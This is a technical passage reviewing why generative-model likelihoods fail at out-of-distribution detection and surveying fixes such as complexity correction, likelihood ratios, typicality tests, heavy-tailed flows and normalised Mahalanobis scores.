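$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{v}{2s^2},$$

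which rises as $v$ falls. For the flow, a second-order approximation around the shared mean gives a similar result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's total pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian. Because the $\alpha$ terms are squared, they cannot make the result negative, so the approximation gives house numbers the higher density whatever the weights. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their density, as the explanation predicts. But the approximation is crude, and this form of it covers only flows with a constant determinant.

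Serrà and colleagues propose that complexity, rather than variance, explains the estimated densities. They estimate an image's complexity as $L(x)$, its size in bits per dimension after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between $L(x)$ and log density was below −0.9 across their collections. Images of a single colour had the highest densities and random noise had the lowest.

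They also tested the idea by simplifying noise images, averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The density rose as the blocks grew. But averaging $n$ independent pixels also divides their variance by $n$. The last step averages over all 1,024 pixels, so each image ends up almost exactly mid-grey. The experiment changes variance and complexity together, so it cannot show which of them raises the density.

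Entropy gives a more general account of why simple data can score well. If inputs come from a distribution $q$ and the model's density is $p_\theta$, the average negative log density splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the inputs. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(q(x)/p_\theta(x)\big)$, which measures how poorly the model fits $q$. A model can fit unfamiliar data badly and still assign it a high average log density if the data's entropy is low enough.

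In the 2018 results, a Glow model trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so their entropy is at most about that much. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on house numbers, which leaves a divergence of at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers badly, but a detector that uses only density misses this because the images have low entropy.

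### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size from the negative log density:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x),$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits per dimension for a house number and 3.5 for a normal photograph, while the compressor needs 2.0 and 4.5. Density alone ranks the photograph as more anomalous, but the corrected scores are 0.4 for the house number and −1.0 for the photograph.

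A compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability of $2^{-L}$, with $L$ counted in total bits, so $S$ compares the trained model with a general-purpose model of images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
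| Digits (MNIST) | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The score in the last row should be 50%, because held-out CIFAR-10 images are normal. Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with Glow's training images, so some of its apparent success may come from having been trained on those images. This matters most for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, where the corrected score is only 12 points above the score for held-out normal images.

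### Dividing by a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that density also does not reliably identify unfamiliar genetic sequences. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will receive sequences from species missing from its training data, since an estimated 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. Ren and colleagues trained a model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model predicted each letter in a 250-letter fragment from the letters before it. DNA letters are discrete, so the model gives a probability instead of a density. Using low probability to flag unfamiliar sequences gave an AUROC of 62.6%.

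The probability of a sequence depended heavily on its GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, but related groups tend to have similar values. An unfamiliar sequence could therefore get a high probability because of its overall composition, without containing any pattern specific to the known bacteria. Similarly, in the clothing and digit images, the correlation between log probability and the share of black pixels was 0.85.

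Ren and colleagues assume that an input has a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which the model treats as independent, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. To remove the background, they train a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some letters or pixel values at random, usually 10–20% of them. The damage destroys much of the semantic structure but leaves general statistics roughly intact. The score is the log likelihood ratio

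$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)},$$

where a low value indicates an unfamiliar input. The background cancels if both models describe it equally well.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for digits against clothing, and from 9.5% to 93.0% for house numbers against CIFAR-10. On the bacteria, the AUROC reached 75.5%, and the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80% fell from 66% to 47%, which is still too high for most uses. Ren and colleagues also chose the amount of damage using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they show that simulated anomalies can replace this data.

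Dividing by a background model applies the definition of Steinwart and colleagues, in which an anomaly has a low density relative to a reference distribution. Plain density uses a uniform reference, while one of the two repairs uses a compressor and the other uses a model of damaged data. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when its denominator is the true distribution of anomalies. With any other denominator, it may do worse than plain density.

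A comparison in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) shows how much it can lose. The model was a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the AUROCs included:

| Unfamiliar images | Density | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 63.0% | 62.9% | 96.7% |
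| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 54.6% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 100% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| Random noise | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |

Noise compresses poorly, so the complexity correction subtracts a large number from an anomaly score that was already correct. The correction averaged 80% over all eight collections, compared with 85% for plain density and 91% for the likelihood ratio. A detector's score on MNIST alone would have given a very different impression.

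Likelihood regret, another ratio in the comparison, did better. It fine-tunes the model on the input being tested and measures how much the likelihood improves. The version that adjusts the encoder scored at least 96% on all eight collections, but a version that adjusts only the latent vector scored between 59% and 80%. Both are slower than an ordinary density score because they need extra optimisation for every input.

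### Checking whether an input is typical

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the density itself instead of a likelihood ratio, and flags an input if its density is unusually low or high.

A distribution's typical set contains the points whose negative log density is close to its average, the entropy $H$. A single input $x$ belongs to the set if

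$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, the condition becomes

$$\tfrac12\left|\,d - \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right| \le \epsilon,$$

which describes the thin shell. At $d=100$, the left side is 50 at the centre, about seven times the standard deviation of $-\log p(x)$, so the test would flag the centre. House numbers might occupy a similar position under a CIFAR-10 model, which would explain why the model never generates anything like them.

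The test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of $M$ inputs and computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log density of the training data. They repeatedly draw batches from held-out normal data and set the threshold so that about 1% of these batches exceed it. With Glow, the test flagged the following shares of unfamiliar batches:

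| Training data | Unfamiliar data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because the average of $M$ independent log densities has a standard deviation $\sqrt M$ times smaller than that of a single log density. This works only if the whole batch comes from one source. A single anomaly among 24 normal inputs shifts the average by a twenty-fifth of its deviation. Also, a detector that screens inputs for a classifier usually has to score them one at a time.

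The test cannot detect unfamiliar data whose densities are typical of the training data, however large the batch. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same distribution of log densities as faces. PixelCNN trained on clothing gave nearly the same distribution to clothing and to NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches at $M=25$. Even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches when the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

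Nalisnick and colleagues also tried flagging batches by their distance from the shell in Glow's latent space. With the CIFAR-10 model, this flagged only 35% of house-number batches at $M=25$, and with the clothing model it flagged no batches of digits. The latent vectors of unfamiliar images can therefore lie close to the shell, so the comparison with the centre of a Gaussian does not apply directly to these flows.

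The test worked markedly better when $\hat H$ was computed from the training images than from images generated by the model. This also suggests an error in the model, because the two averages would be almost the same if the model matched its data.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) raise a more basic objection to typicality in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times. The result will almost always contain about 75 heads, so 100 heads lies outside the typical set. Yet that sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one such sequence in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads keeps the set the same size but makes it more probable, so small size and high probability are not reasons to prefer the typical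 set. A typicality test instead relies, again, on an assumption about anomalies, in this case that 100 heads is suspicious, presumably because a faulty coin would produce it far more often.

Density of states estimation extends the idea. In the simplified form that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe, one computes the log density of every training input, estimates the distribution $\hat g$ of these values, and scores a new input by

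$$-\log \hat g\big(\log p_\theta(x)\big).$$

This flags any input whose log density was rare in training, including one whose log density falls in a gap between two common values. The full method fits a kernel density estimate or a one-class support vector machine to several statistics of the model, which may separate inputs that have the same density but differ in other statistics. In published results, it does not beat plain density on every kind of unfamiliar data.

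### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the failures on estimation error. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution never produces images of house numbers. Their true density would then be zero, so a model that gives these images a high density would be wrong.

A model can give unfamiliar images higher probability than normal ones and still generate good images. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 100 unfamiliar ones. If a model moves just 0.01% of the probability from the normal images to the unfamiliar ones, each unfamiliar image becomes slightly more probable than each normal one. The model then generates an unfamiliar image about once in 10,000 samples, and its average log probability on normal images falls by only 0.0001, so ordinary tests of a generative model would barely detect the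 error.

The observed gap is much larger, but it is possible in high dimensions. Suppose the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a total probability of 1% and a density $10^{994}$ times that of normal images. If the density is roughly even within each group, house numbers occupy about $10^{-996}$ times the volume of normal images. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 47% as wide in every direction is that much smaller. Smooth images allow far fewer combinations of pixel values than textured ones, so such a difference is plausible.

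The same arithmetic fits the typical-set explanation. In both accounts, house numbers have a high density but take up so little volume that the model almost never generates them. The accounts differ on whether this is also true of the true distribution. No one knows the true density of natural images, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that their assumption is untestable.

Changes to the models give indirect evidence for estimation error. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows learn local correlations between pixels and general-purpose transformations not specific to the training images. Modifying the coupling layers improved detection but lowered the likelihood of normal images. They also trained a flow to lower the density of particular unfamiliar images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did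 the same with PixelCNN++, and the likelihood of normal images stayed high. A model can therefore fit the normal data about equally well without this failure, but ordinary training does not seem to find one. Training a model to lower the density of unfamiliar images requires examples of them, so these experiments don't show how to find a better model from normal data alone.

Combining several models that fit the training data equally well made little difference in two studies. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues for averaging over such models because a single trained model hides the uncertainty. But Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five separately trained Glow models in 2018 and got almost the same result as with one. Ren and colleagues scored inputs by the mean log likelihood across five models minus its variance. This score reached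 only 22.1% for digits against clothing and 62.8% on the bacteria, almost the same as a single model. Models with the same architecture and training objective apparently make the same mistake, so disagreement between them does not reveal it.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns against taking the failures as proof of a bad model, because even a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce them. The failures therefore do not require a deep network. But a Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so its failure does not show that the true density would fail.

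Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object that if the true distributions of normal and unfamiliar images overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. This is correct, but the overlap may be so small that the unavoidable errors never occur in practice. They further object that, with overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar images better than the true distribution can. They demonstrated this by treating one Glow model as the true distribution and training another on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images, the true density had an AUROC of 96% and the imperfect copy 98%. This result counts against the expectation that better density estimates bring better detection, but it does not rule out overlap.

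The disagreement continues in recent work. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) notes that later papers have contested the typical-set explanation, and tries to explain the failures without assuming that normal and unfamiliar data overlap. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists typicality, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations, and describes a shift from densities towards models' latent representations. Its method tests the latent vector of a single input for goodness of fit. In a factorised latent space, the coordinates should behave like independent draws of noise, so one image gives many values to test and no batch is needed.

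Testing for unfamiliar inputs in noise space may work less well with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *The Signal in the Noise* mentions an earlier method that relies on these models mapping even unfamiliar inputs approximately to the noise distribution. The closer the mapped inputs are to that distribution, the less such a test can detect.

### Would a perfect density be enough?

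Le Lan and Dinh argue that better estimation cannot solve the problem, because density depends on the coordinates, as in the example of payments measured in pounds or on a logarithmic scale. They propose that an invertible change of coordinates should not change which inputs count as anomalies, given unlimited data and a perfect model. Density thresholds violate this principle even in one dimension.

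Let $X$ be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere and no value is more anomalous than another. Now record $Z=X^2$ instead. Squaring is invertible on this interval, so $Z$ carries exactly the same information. The probability that $Z\le z$ is the probability that $X\le\sqrt z$, which is $\sqrt z$, and the density is its derivative:

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt z}.$$

Suppose $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and we record $z=X^2$. The density of $z$ is $1/(2\sqrt z)$, which is 5 at $z=0.01$ and about 0.56 at $z=0.81$. Squaring packs the small values together, so the density is highest near 0 even though the underlying data are the same. A detector that flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density then flags every $X$ above 0.95. If we record $z=\sqrt X$ instead, the density is $2z$, and the detector flags every $X$ below 0.05.

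A typicality test does not escape the problem. For the original $X$, every value is perfectly typical. For $Z=X^2$, the negative log density is $\log(2x)$ and the entropy is $\log 2 - 1$, so the test statistic for a single input is

$$\big|\log(2x) - (\log 2 - 1)\big| = |\log x + 1| .$$

This is zero at $x\approx0.37$, 1 at $x=1$ and about 2 at $x=0.05$. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test flags every $X$ below 0.05. Density and typicality therefore flag opposite ends of the same data, even though both use the exact density in the same coordinates.

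Le Lan and Dinh prove that coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Take a positive density $p$ and any continuous score $s$ that stays above some positive number. Keep all the coordinates except the last, and replace that one by

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt .$$

The new coordinate stretches space by a factor of $p/s$ at each point. Dividing the old density $p$ by this factor gives the new density, which equals the chosen score $s$.

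Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is an invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A flow could therefore map its training data to a perfect Gaussian and still place a familiar input in the tail and an unfamiliar one near the centre.

These maps are artificial, but ordinary data also come in coordinates that someone chose, for instance through a camera's settings or an image format. Le Lan and Dinh give an example in which most pixels are nearly black and spread over a range of colours, while a few are white and occupy a range with a thousandth of the volume. If there are a thousand times as many black pixels as white ones, both groups have the same density. A density threshold then treats them alike, although the white pixels look like the anomalies to a person.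 Text has no continuous coordinates, but its probability similarly depends on how one splits it into tokens or merges variants of a word.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that no change of coordinates can give a positive density to an input whose density is zero. If all anomalies lie outside the support, the region where the true density is positive, a perfect density estimate detects them in any coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. House numbers might still have an extremely low true density, but their detection would no longer be guaranteed in every coordinate system.

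Likelihood ratios avoid this dependence on coordinates. A change of coordinates divides the density of normal data and the background density by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the squaring example, if the background is also uniform in $X$, the ratio is 1 everywhere before and after squaring. The user must still choose the background distribution, but that choice is now explicit.

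### Can a detector learn from normal data alone?

Even with a perfect density and fixed coordinates, a detector cannot catch every kind of anomaly. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that if a score is computed from a single input and different inputs can share it, some distribution of anomalies has exactly the same distribution of scores as normal data, so the AUROC is 50%.

They illustrate this with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. They create anomalies by moving each normal point along its circle around the origin until it lies on the diagonal line through the origin. The density depends only on distance from the origin, which this move doesn't change, so any density or typicality score performs at chance. Yet normal data fall exactly on the line with probability zero, so a detector that checked whether an input was on the line would catch every anomaly without a false alarm.

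One could use a different score, but normal data do not show which one to choose. Suppose normal data are uniform between 0 and 1, and anomalies are uniform over either the lower half or the upper half. A detector flags a share $a$ of the lower half and a share $b$ of the upper half. If anomalies fall in the lower half, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + (1-a) = 1 + \frac{b-a}{2},$$

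and if they fall in the upper half, to $1+(a-b)/2$. The average of the two is always 1, the same as for flagging inputs at random. A detector that knew which half to flag could reduce the total to 0.5. More normal data cannot supply this knowledge, because the normal data are identical in both cases.

Learning from normal data alone therefore requires a restriction on the anomalies. With a finite sample, it is not enough to assume that they never fall where normal data do. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal slots, with normal data spread evenly over all but one of them and anomalies only in that one. The true density separates the two perfectly, but 1,000 training points leave about 90% of the slots empty, and the slot with the anomalies looks like the other empty ones. A detector that accepts empty slots misses every anomaly, while one that flags them also flags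 about 90% of new normal inputs.

To rule out this case, one must assume that the normal region has no gaps too narrow for the sample to reveal. DROCC makes this kind of assumption by treating most points more than a distance $r$ from the training data as anomalies. This requires the training points to lie closer together than $r$. Data become sparse in high dimensions, so unless their intrinsic dimension is low, $r$ must be large and the detector can learn to recognise only anomalies far from normal data.

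## What do heavy tails do to the boundary and the threshold?

Normal data can be sparse even in one dimension if extreme values are common. For instance, network traffic and daily stock returns include values many times larger than the typical one. The detector should accept these values because they are normal, but they lie far from the centre and often far from one another.

### How fast the accepted region grows

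Let $R$ be the distance of a normal input from the centre. It has a power-law tail if, for large $r$,

$$P(R>r) \approx C\,r^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ is the tail index, and a smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. Cutting false alarms tenfold requires multiplying the radius of a spherical boundary by $10^{1/\beta}$, and therefore its volume in $D$ dimensions by $10^{D/\beta}$. With $\beta=3$, the radius grows 2.15 times and the volume in ten dimensions about 2,150 times. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the two-sided cut-off only from 2.58 to 3.29 standard deviations, a factor of 1.28. In ten dimensions, the same change increases a Gaussian's radius by 13% and its volume 3.4 times.

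Suppose anomalies are spread uniformly over a region 10,000 times as large as the one the detector accepts at a 1% false alarm rate, so that it misses 0.01% of them. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the miss rate to about 0.03% for Gaussian data, but to 22% for data with the power-law tail. The concentration assumption still formally holds for the power-law data, but the region containing 99.9% of it is no longer small.

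A logarithmic scale can help, because the same tenfold reduction then adds only 0.77 to the cut-off. A detector that works with $\log R$ therefore has a compact accepted region, but it assumes that anomalies spread evenly over orders of magnitude.

A power law is also hard to recognise from a limited sample. In the earlier example of payments whose logarithms are Gaussian, one payment in 100 exceeds about £1,020 and one in 1,000 exceeds about £2,200. The second cut-off is again 2.15 times the first, although these payments do not follow a power law. The difference appears only further out, where the cut-off for one payment in 10,000 is higher by a factor of 1.88 instead of the power law's 2.15.

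### What extreme values do to training

Deep SVDD's squared-distance loss gives extreme points a large share of the loss. If the distance $R$ from the center satisfies $P(R>r)=r^{-\beta}$ for $r\ge1$ and $\beta>2$, points beyond $r$ contribute a share $r^{2-\beta}$ of the expected loss. With $\beta=3$, the farthest 1% of points contribute 22%, compared with 2.6% for a ten-dimensional Gaussian. If $\beta\le2$, the expected squared distance is infinite, and the sample average does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

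Extreme points also shift the centre. In a set of 1,000 training points, one point 5,000 units from the mean of the others moves the overall mean by 5 units. Deep SVDD fixes its centre at the mean of the network's initial outputs, so the shift remains throughout training.

The network may not compress extreme input values. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. The lengths of the representations therefore have the same tail index as the lengths of the inputs, unless the network maps the extreme directions to zero. Omitting biases to help prevent collapse thus also preserves heavy tails in the representations.

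Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, showed how badly a network can learn from heavy-tailed inputs. They drew up to 100 input features from Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal its tail index. The network had to predict a value equal to the last feature plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the best achievable mean squared error was 1. With 100 features and 5,000 training examples, the median test errors over five runs were:

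| Tail index of the inputs | ReLU network | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (nearly Gaussian) | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 336 | 102,000 |

The test inputs also had heavy tails, so a few extreme test points may account for much of the error. Deep SVDD was not part of the experiment, but its loss is also a squared error.

### Extreme values or a rare subgroup?

Normal inputs can also lie far out because they belong to a rare subgroup. Suppose one hospital supplies 0.5% of the scans in a training set, and its scanner makes brighter images. A sphere around the other scans may reject every scan from that hospital while the overall false alarm rate stays below 1%. Yet if the hospital's scans closely resemble one another, their density may be high enough for the true level set to include them as a separate piece. In that case, the detector flags them because its boundary is a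 single sphere, which cannot have two pieces.

Nearest-neighbour distances help distinguish a subgroup from a heavy tail. Members of a subgroup lie close together, whereas the outermost points of a power-law tail lie far apart. With a tail index of 3, the largest distance from the centre has a 50% chance of exceeding the second largest by at least 26%, however large the sample. More data will fill in a subgroup, but will also add points even further out in a heavy tail. A subgroup therefore needs more examples or a more flexible boundary, while a heavy tail needs a different scale or an explicit model of the tail.

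### Why a flow with a Gaussian base has light tails

Many normalising flows cannot represent a power-law tail at all, as Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved. A flow generates data by applying a map $T$, the inverse of the network $f$ that computes densities, to a vector $z$ from a base distribution, usually a Gaussian. Suppose $T$ has bounded slope, so that moving $z$ by one unit moves the output by at most $M$ units. Then $\|T(z)\| \le \|T(0)\| + M\|z\|$, and therefore

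$$P\big(\|T(z)\|>r\big) \le P\!\left(\|z\| > \frac{r-\|T(0)\|}{M}\right).$$

The right side is a Gaussian tail, which eventually falls faster than any power of $r$. In one dimension, with $M=10$ and $T(0)=0$, the probability of an output beyond 100 is at most about $10^{-23}$. For a tail that falls as $r^{-3}$, that probability is $10^{-6}$.

Slopes are usually bounded. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out that linear layers and the common activations (ReLU, tanh and sigmoid) all have bounded slopes. Some flows multiply their inputs by the exponential of a network's output, which could in principle produce heavier tails, but Jaini and colleagues found that this made training on heavy-tailed data unstable. They describe flows that use bounded functions instead.

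The simplest flow only shifts and rescales its input, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian. When a feature is heavy-tailed, this fit can give a higher anomaly score to a much more common input. Suppose there are two independent features with mean zero, where the first has $P(|x_1|>r)=r^{-3}$ for $r\ge1$, and hence a variance of 3, and the second is standard Gaussian. An input with $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 33, while one with a typical $x_1$ of 1 and $x_2=5$ scores about 25. But the first feature reaches 10 in size once in 1,000 inputs, and the second reaches 5 about once in 1.7 million.

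Jaini and colleagues confirmed the limit in an experiment. They trained Real-NVP, a widely used flow, on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. They then estimated the tail coefficient, the reciprocal of the tail index, as 0.15 for the Gaussian base, 0.81 for the data and 0.15 for the trained flow. These estimates are rough, since the exact values for the base and the data are 0 and 0.5, but the trained flow's tail was clearly closer to that of its base than to that of the data.

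They remedy this by using Student's t as the base distribution and learning its degrees of freedom along with the network. On the same data, this tail-adaptive flow reached a coefficient of 0.80. On five standard datasets, it improved the average log likelihood only slightly, but that average is a weak test of the tails because it includes few extreme points.

A single learned value for the degrees of freedom gives every dimension the same tail. Later methods let the value differ between dimensions, but a flow that mixes dimensions can undo this. The sum of a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed variable is heavy-tailed, so one linear layer can spread the heavy tail. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) raises this objection even to the most flexible of these base distributions. An earlier method, marginal tail-adaptive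 flows, keeps light-tailed and heavy-tailed dimensions separate throughout the network.

Hickling and Prangle object that a heavy-tailed base feeds extreme values into the network's layers, the situation in which their regression networks failed. They keep the Gaussian base and add a last step to each coordinate:

$$R(z) = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(z)}{\lambda}\Big[P(|Z|>|z|)^{-\lambda}-1\Big],$$

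where $Z$ is standard Gaussian and $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of the desired tail index. With $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=1/3$, the Gaussian value 2.58 becomes 10.9 and 3.29 becomes 27. When the flow scores an input, it applies this step in reverse first, so the network receives values whose extremes are already compressed.

They tested this on 50-dimensional synthetic data. With a tail index of 1, their method's negative log likelihood per dimension (lower is better) was 2.54, compared with 2.62 and 2.65 for two flows with heavy-tailed bases. A flow with a Gaussian base did not train reliably. At an index of 0.5 the gap was wider, with scores of 3.68, 5.22 and 7.49, and at 30 all the methods scored 1.47. On daily returns of 100 to 300 stocks, the advantage over the better heavy-tailed base was small. Estimating the tail indices first and then fixing them worked better on the stocks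 than learning them with the rest of the flow.

None of these experiments measured anomaly detection. Modeling the tail more accurately should correct rankings like the one in the two-feature example, but it cannot shrink the region that normal data occupy. When data are heavy-tailed, a low false alarm rate requires a very large region even if the density is known exactly.

### The Mahalanobis detector and feature norms

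A Gaussian fit is also the basis of one of the most widely used detectors for image classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector takes the features $\phi(x)$ from the layer just before the class scores. It computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, then scores an input by its distance from the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

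The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. When the classes' covariances actually differ, a normal input can score as more anomalous than an anomaly. Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, so the shared variance is 5. An anomaly four standard deviations from the mean of the narrow class scores $16/5=3.2$, while a normal input two standard deviations from the mean of the wide class scores $36/5=7.2$.

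*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the detector's uneven performance to violations of both assumptions. High-dimensional Gaussian features should lie in a thin shell, with nearly constant length. In SwinV2-B, an image network with 1,024 features, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, and their distribution had heavy tails. Images with long feature vectors got high anomaly scores whether or not they were normal, and unfamiliar images with short vectors were scored as normal.

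These tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, but they aren't necessarily power laws. Pixel values are bounded, so a continuous network's features are bounded too, and a power law could hold only over a limited range.

The proposed fix is to divide every feature vector by its length, $\phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, before computing the means, the covariance and the scores. Müller and Hein tested it without retraining on 44 public networks that classify ImageNet photographs, using five collections of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, which is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Averaged over the five collections, some of the results were:

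| Network | Original features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet50, trained with a contrastive loss | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet50, standard | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Mean of all 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation reduced the miss rate for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with "augreg", a recipe of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already behaved much as a Gaussian model predicts, so normalisation had little to correct. The average improvement was 7.6 percentage points, and the contrastive ResNet50 alone accounts for more than one of those points.

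The improvement was clearest on synthetic images such as noise and plain colours, which often produce short feature vectors. With the original features, SwinV2-B missed more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such tests, and a CLIP-based network did so in 14. After normalisation, neither network missed more than 10% in any of the tests.

False alarms also became more evenly spread across classes. At a 5% false alarm rate, the rejected normal images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the original SwinV2-B features and from 728 with the normalised ones. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, about 923 classes would have at least one false alarm. Some classes still received far more than their share.

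Normalisation discards the length of the feature vector, so a detector that uses it cannot detect an anomaly that changes only that length. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide the vector by its length raised to an adjustable power, where 0 leaves the features unchanged and 1 normalises them fully. The best power differed between networks and datasets. They choose it from normal data alone, using the local intrinsic dimension and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. This often worked better than fixing the power at 0 or 1.

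### Kernels and depths made for heavy tails

A Gaussian kernel falls so fast that a one-class support vector machine can hardly rank distant inputs. At ten kernel widths from a training point, its value is $e^{-50}$, about $2\times10^{-22}$. Bourigault and Mandic (2025), in *Kernel-Based Anomaly Detection Using Generalized Hyperbolic Processes*, replace it with

$$K(x,y) = \int g(x-u)\,g(y-u)\,du,$$

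where $g$ is a generalised hyperbolic density, a family that allows for skewness and heavier tails. They state that the kernel decays exponentially with distance, which is slower than a Gaussian but still much faster than a power law.

With a one-class support vector machine on synthetic data, the new kernel raised AUROC from 97.6% to 99.7%, while Deep SVDD scored 98.4%. Accuracy rose from 96.5% to 98.7% on KDDCup99, a network-intrusion dataset, and from 96.8% to 97.1% on ForestCover, a forest-type dataset. Training on the synthetic data took 1.6 seconds instead of 0.008, and the new kernel has more settings to tune.

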